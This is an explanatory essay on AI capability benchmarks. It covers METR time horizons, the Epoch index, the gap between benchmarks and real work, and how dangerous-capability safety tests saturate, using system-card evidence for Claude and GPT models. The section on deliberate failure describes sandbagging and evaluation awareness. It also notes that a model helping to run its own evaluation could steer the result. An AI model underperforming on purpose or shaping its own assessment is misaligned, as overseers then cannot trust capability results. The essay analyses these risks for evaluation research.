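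Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, in which each additional unit represents the same amount of improvement. If so, the data can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, and whether progress appears to be accelerating may depend on the scale. The Epoch index has risen in fairly straight lines, while time horizons have risen exponentially. Lewis regards these as much the same trend on different scales, because the index rises roughly with the logarithm of the time horizon.

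Lewis compares two consecutive versions of Claude to show why hours can't be equal units of capability. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If every minute counted equally, this one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Hours do measure how long a person would need for a task, but that time grows very quickly with difficulty. A child might take seconds to answer a times-table question and weeks to answer a university one, even though the second isn't thousands of times harder in any other sense.

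The Epoch index has this problem too, because its distances between models depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, differing only in position and steepness. A different curve might fit the scores about as well but give different distances. Without this assumption, we can recover only the order of the models.

Some claims remain true when the scale changes. The date a model passes an eight-hour horizon is the same whether we plot hours, doublings or square roots. A sudden change of pace is also fairly robust to a change of scale. Suppose an index is rising by 15 points a year and switches overnight to 29. The models released just before and just after the switch are at almost the same place on the scale, so any smooth stretching multiplies both slopes by the same factor and the ratio is still 1.9. If the pace picks up gradually over two years,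 a different scale could make the acceleration disappear. Evaluators have only a few models a year, so they have to measure slopes over long periods, which makes it hard to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

This defence doesn't work if the scale itself bends. Lewis suspects this happened around 2024, when the Epoch index and the time horizon both appeared to speed up. At about that time, the best models had mastered most of METR's very short tasks, and their further gains came from longer ones. A long task can magnify a small improvement because it takes many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 35% to 60%.

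The Epoch index may have a similar bend. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have, on average, about one and a half times the discrimination of earlier ones. Many of them also test the kind of reasoning that newer models are good at. Two measures with the same bend can both show an acceleration that didn't happen. Lewis describes this evidence as far from conclusive. Reasoning models also arrived in 2024 and could plausibly have caused a real speed-up at the same time.

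The note for METR makes a more modest claim for time horizons than many of their users do. It describes them as a way to express benchmark results in intuitive human terms, and it treats the long-run trend as the most useful result. Forecasters can use that trend to estimate when models will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, even if time horizons don't measure capability in equal units. But they still have to assume that the horizon will keep doubling at the same rate, which the data so far can't guarantee.

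### Do easily marked tasks overstate real work?

Even a time horizon that is accurate for METR's tasks can be misleading about other work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample. METR's original paper acknowledged several differences from real work: a program marks every task, models don't have to deal with other agents, resources are seldom tight, and few mistakes have lasting consequences. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

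A METR author concedes that it is hard to build automatically marked tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance, because developers can train models on similar tasks.

Naam compares METR's trend with records from inside AI companies. After an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates of this task length, the 80% horizon, were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

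OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for two groups of research tasks. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups, METR's formula turns these rates into approximate horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
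| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The calculation for 80% is rough because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the table, but its result for October is close to Naam's figure. Critics and defenders of the trend may therefore disagree partly because they use different success rates. A model that succeeds half the time may be very useful to someone who can check the work and try again, but even 80% may be too low for someone who needs to hand over the task without checking the result.

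The two sides also measure human time differently. OpenAI's tasks come from people who know the company's code, while METR's contractors start without that knowledge and, by an estimate Naam cites, can take up to ten times as long. At that rate, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might take a METR contractor more than two and a half hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. OpenAI could check how much of the gap is real by timing outside contractors on a sample of its internal tasks.

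## What can a safety test still show once models pass it?

AI companies also run benchmarks to find out whether a new model could do serious harm, for example by helping to develop a biological weapon. They often can't test the dangerous task itself, so they test something easier that the task requires. Suppose the leader of a summer camp wants to know which children could swim across the lake, and asks each child to swim one length of a pool. A child who can't swim the length can't cross the lake, but finishing it doesn't show that a child can cross.

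If a model fails a test that is easier than the dangerous task, evaluators can rule out the dangerous ability, but a pass doesn't show whether the model has it. Once every model passes, the test can no longer rule out the ability in any of them, even if the grading is perfect.

The same thing happens with less clear-cut tests. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 models could do a dangerous task, and 98% of those would pass an easier test. If 40% of the other 700 also pass, then 426 models fail, and 6 of them have the dangerous ability. Failing therefore lowers the chance that a model has the ability from 30% to 1.4%. Now suppose the other 700 improve until 98% of them pass too. Of the 980 models that pass, 294 have the dangerous ability, which is still 30%, so the evaluator learns nothing from a pass.

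A safety test that every model fails is ideal for ruling out an ability, even though it can't rank models as a leaderboard does. It can stop being useful while scores are still well below the maximum, because a single pass by the model in question means the test can no longer rule out the ability.

### The tests that Claude Opus 4.6 passed

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, is unusually open about tests that had stopped being useful. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases a model's safeguards on its capabilities, so the company had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed either of two thresholds. The first was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, and the second was the ability to give substantial help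 to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Anthropic also tests cybersecurity capabilities, although the policy sets no threshold for them.

| Area | Task | Pass mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Make a small calculation program run faster | 100 times faster | 190 times at best, or 427 with an experimental harness |
| AI research | Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
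| AI research | Scaled-down research projects | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| AI research | Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of the harder test cases | 66% |
| Biology | Six computational tasks | A lower limit for each task | Passed all six, the first Claude model to do so |
| Biology | Questions about engineering harmless organisms | None, but biologists with doctorates scored 14% on some of them | 60% |
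| Cybersecurity | Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | None | 93% per attempt, 100% within 30 attempts |

Although the model failed the compiler task, Anthropic judged that set of AI-research tests saturated or close to it and stopped using them. It also described all its cybersecurity tests as saturated, including CyberGym, on which Opus 4.6 scored 66%. CyberGym could still rank models, since a later one could score noticeably higher, but a model that solves two-thirds of the tasks has much of the ability being tested.

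Opus 4.6 did fall short on one of the easier tests. Anthropic uses 45 of the harder tasks from SWE-bench Verified as an early checkpoint, with a pass mark of 50%, and the model solved an average of 21.24, or 47%. However, OpenAI's audit had found many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If three of the 45 are impossible to pass, Opus 4.6 solved more than half of the rest. Faulty tasks that only slightly understate a model's ability on a leaderboard can make a capable model look safe in a safety test.

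A poor harness can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours to make a calculation program 200 times faster, and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6's best speedup was just under 200 times with the standard harness and well over 300 times with an experimental one. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic ran several versions of the model, including some without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and reported the highest score.

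### What Anthropic relied on instead

Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff because most of the AI-research tests could no longer rule anything out. It asked whether three more months of work on Opus 4.6's tools and harness would probably enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. All five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection, so the company reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do the job. Following up was reasonable, since several of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. But Anthropic reports no similar follow-up with the other eleven, and rechecking just the five could only lower the number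 who thought the model could do the job.

Even an undisputed result of zero out of 16 would be weak evidence. If 17% of Anthropic's staff thought the model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic based its judgement of both the capability and the risk mainly on this survey. METR treated informal staff polls at Anthropic as very weak evidence.

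Anthropic also found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but a new human researcher would have found straightforward. This is better evidence because a model that can't do routine parts of a job can't do the whole job. It would be more convincing if outsiders could see the tasks.

In biology, Anthropic relied mainly on expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, and on uplift trials, which test whether people do better with AI help. In one trial, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours each to plan new biological work. Those with AI help scored about twice as high as those who had only the internet, but the expert graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

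In another trial, experts wrote laboratory protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Protocols written with Opus 4.6's help had an average of 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic would continue to rule out the dangerous ability unless the average fell below 1.8. The average with Opus 4.5's help was 5.6, but this doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was less helpful, because its users had three days and Opus 4.5's users had four.

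### Later models

The evidence for later models has continued to shift from test scores to judgement. *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model beat top human performance on every automated AI-research task. It also reports a new staff survey in which one of 18 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic still concluded that the model hadn't crossed its threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

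By September, Anthropic was asking a different question about AI research, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 bases its conclusion partly on internal measures that showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. In biology, the *System Card* concludes that the model can help with known weapons but not new ones, because Opus 5.5 had several of the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

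Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which specialists worked with the model on one project about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

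Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher biology threshold, but wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed it. He rejects the company's conclusion about AI research, because METR had just estimated that progress at Anthropic was about 1.9 times as fast as before.

In cybersecurity, evaluators can test something much closer to the dangerous task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. At that level, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

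GPT-6.2 Astra is at the same level. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems during tests by Irregular, a security firm. This success directly demonstrates a dangerous ability. Nobody can safely demonstrate the same for a biological weapon, so evaluators in biology have to keep relying on easier tasks.

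Models have not yet saturated some cybersecurity tests. No model solved the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's tests or broke into a fully protected target. Those challenges could help rule out a greater ability, but OpenAI has no level above Critical. Anthropic's tests can also still distinguish between its models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Neither score, however, rules out the ability to find flaws.

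### A model may fail on purpose

Using a low score to rule out a dangerous capability also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. A model that has the capability but deliberately underperforms will appear to lack it. AI evaluators call this sandbagging.

OpenAI's own biology tests showed little change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and some scores fell slightly. Mowshowitz suspects that the newer model recognised the tests and made less effort, deliberately or not. That is only a guess, and a model can also get worse at one subject as it gets better at others. But the two explanations have opposite implications for safety.

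*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These audits examine how a model behaves, so they don't show that it hid an ability. Cheema mainly complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changes what the model does. An evaluator relying on a failed test needs to know at least whether suspicion makes the model try harder or less hard.

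### Will today's tests still work in mid-2027?

In early 2026, a researcher who works on AI evaluations predicted that if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities by mid-2027. Opus 4.6 had just passed tests that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous abilities in earlier models, and it was completing most of METR's tasks. Harder tests cost more, partly because they need human baselines, and they take so long to build that models may be able to pass them by the time they are finished.

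The first assumption, that progress continues at the same rate, has held so far. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from the 27 hours that public models reached in November 2026 to about 110 hours by the end of June 2027. That is nearly three working weeks, so a test of one-day or two-day tasks would rule out very little.

The prediction also requires every existing test, even the hardest, to stop working. Irregular's 15 unsolved challenges might still be too hard for models in mid-2027. Outside cybersecurity, the best model solved only two of 68 problems in the official run of FrontierMath Erdős. But a model might fail every Erdős problem and still be able to carry out a damaging cyberattack. Evaluators therefore need tasks that current models can't do but that anyone with the dangerous ability could.

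Safety tests will stop ruling out some abilities because models really have them. No accurate test could now rule out the cyber abilities that OpenAI says Astra has, however much evaluators spent on it. In those cases, the company needs better safeguards more than a harder benchmark.

The prediction seems right for most tests of AI research, since Anthropic's tests had largely stopped working by February 2026. It is less convincing as a claim about every benchmark. Even if it came true, companies could still get evidence from uplift trials, expert forecasts and outside auditors with access to company information, all of which the researcher who made the prediction also suggested.

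### What the alternatives require from experts

Uplift trials come closest to measuring danger because they test what people can do with a model, but they need a lot of specialist time. The 20 biologists in Anthropic's trial could have spent up to 400 hours in total, and the 32 participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise about 500, before anyone graded their work. That is much less than the 2,000 hours needed to grade one model on GDPval, but the participants have to be specialists in the right part of biology, and the graders have to recognise a workable plan that nobody has tried before.

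A trial of this size can also miss important differences. If the 20 biologists were in two equal groups, a difference in the groups' average scores would have to be almost a full standard deviation to be statistically significant. Anthropic found no significant difference between people using Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but with so few participants, the newer model could have been considerably more helpful. Trials also take time. Anthropic ran its trials on an earlier version of Opus 4.6 and used automated tests to check that the final version had similar abilities.

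Expert red-teaming is more flexible, because the experts can follow up anything that worries them. More than a dozen experts tested Opus 4.6. They found it useful for summarising research and producing ideas quickly, but it was overconfident, invented citations and couldn't reliably tell good ideas from implausible ones. These findings are more informative than a score about what a malicious user would gain, but they are harder to compare across models, because another group of experts might ask different questions or apply a different standard.

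Staff surveys need the least expert time. If each of the 16 people surveyed at Anthropic spent half an hour answering, the survey took one working day of staff time. Employees also know the work better than most outsiders could. But they are judging their own company's product, and their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how much faster AI is progressing, because extra work on a research problem can bring diminishing returns.

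Outside assessors who work inside a company can examine what models do in everyday research, so they don't have to rely on a fixed test. METR, for example, examined Anthropic's data for eleven weeks. Such work may take only a few people, but they have to understand frontier AI research, have no stake in the company's success and be trusted with its secrets. The company also controls what they see and can redact what they publish.

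One assessor isn't always enough. According to Mowshowitz, when outside groups tested GPT-6.2 Astra's biology abilities, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found improvements in some areas and declines in others. Two experts thought the model was generally weak at coming up with threats. The assessors may have been testing different abilities, so they could all be right, but a company that hired only one would have had a misleadingly simple result.

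Companies can save some expert time by using AI models to help with evaluations. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its tests and analyse the results under time pressure. The company warns that a model with harmful goals could use such work to influence its own assessment, although it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

### What happens to thresholds and rules

Anthropic's threshold for automating a researcher doesn't mention a benchmark, so it still made sense after models saturated the company's tests. But deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold now depends much more on judgement, which outsiders can't check as easily as a score.

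Companies can also change a threshold. In earlier rounds of the virus-protocol trial, Anthropic treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures as an important sign of increasing ability. For Opus 4.6, it consulted experts and lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it believes better reflects the obstacles people would meet when carrying out a complex protocol in practice. Opus 4.6's users averaged 6.6, above both thresholds. But the online summary *claude mythos preview* reports that Mythos Preview's users averaged 4.3, which would have crossed the old threshold if the trials were scored the same way.

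The new figure may well be more realistic, and Anthropic announced it two months before publishing the Mythos Preview results. Still, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has made a threshold more accurate or just more convenient. Publishing the experts' reasons and reporting results against both the old and new thresholds for a while would help them judge.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, moved further from fixed thresholds toward an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, another summary of the Mythos Preview report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, then updated the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company can change the policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust it. A flexible policy can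 keep up with new evidence, but the company can also relax it more easily when a model is ready for release.

The effect of saturation on a rule depends on what the rule requires. Suppose a regulator demands extra security for every model that scores above 50% on a hacking test. Once all new models score that high, the rule still protects the models that need it, although it may also cover some that don't. If the regulator instead bans the release of models that score above 50%, the rule will block every new model, and developers will press for a different test or a higher limit.

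A developer can also apply the safeguards for a threshold before it is sure that a model has crossed it. If a model could automate an entry-level researcher, Anthropic's policy required a certain level of security and a detailed case that the company had reduced the risks from the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but the model already had the required security, and the company published a report on the risks anyway.
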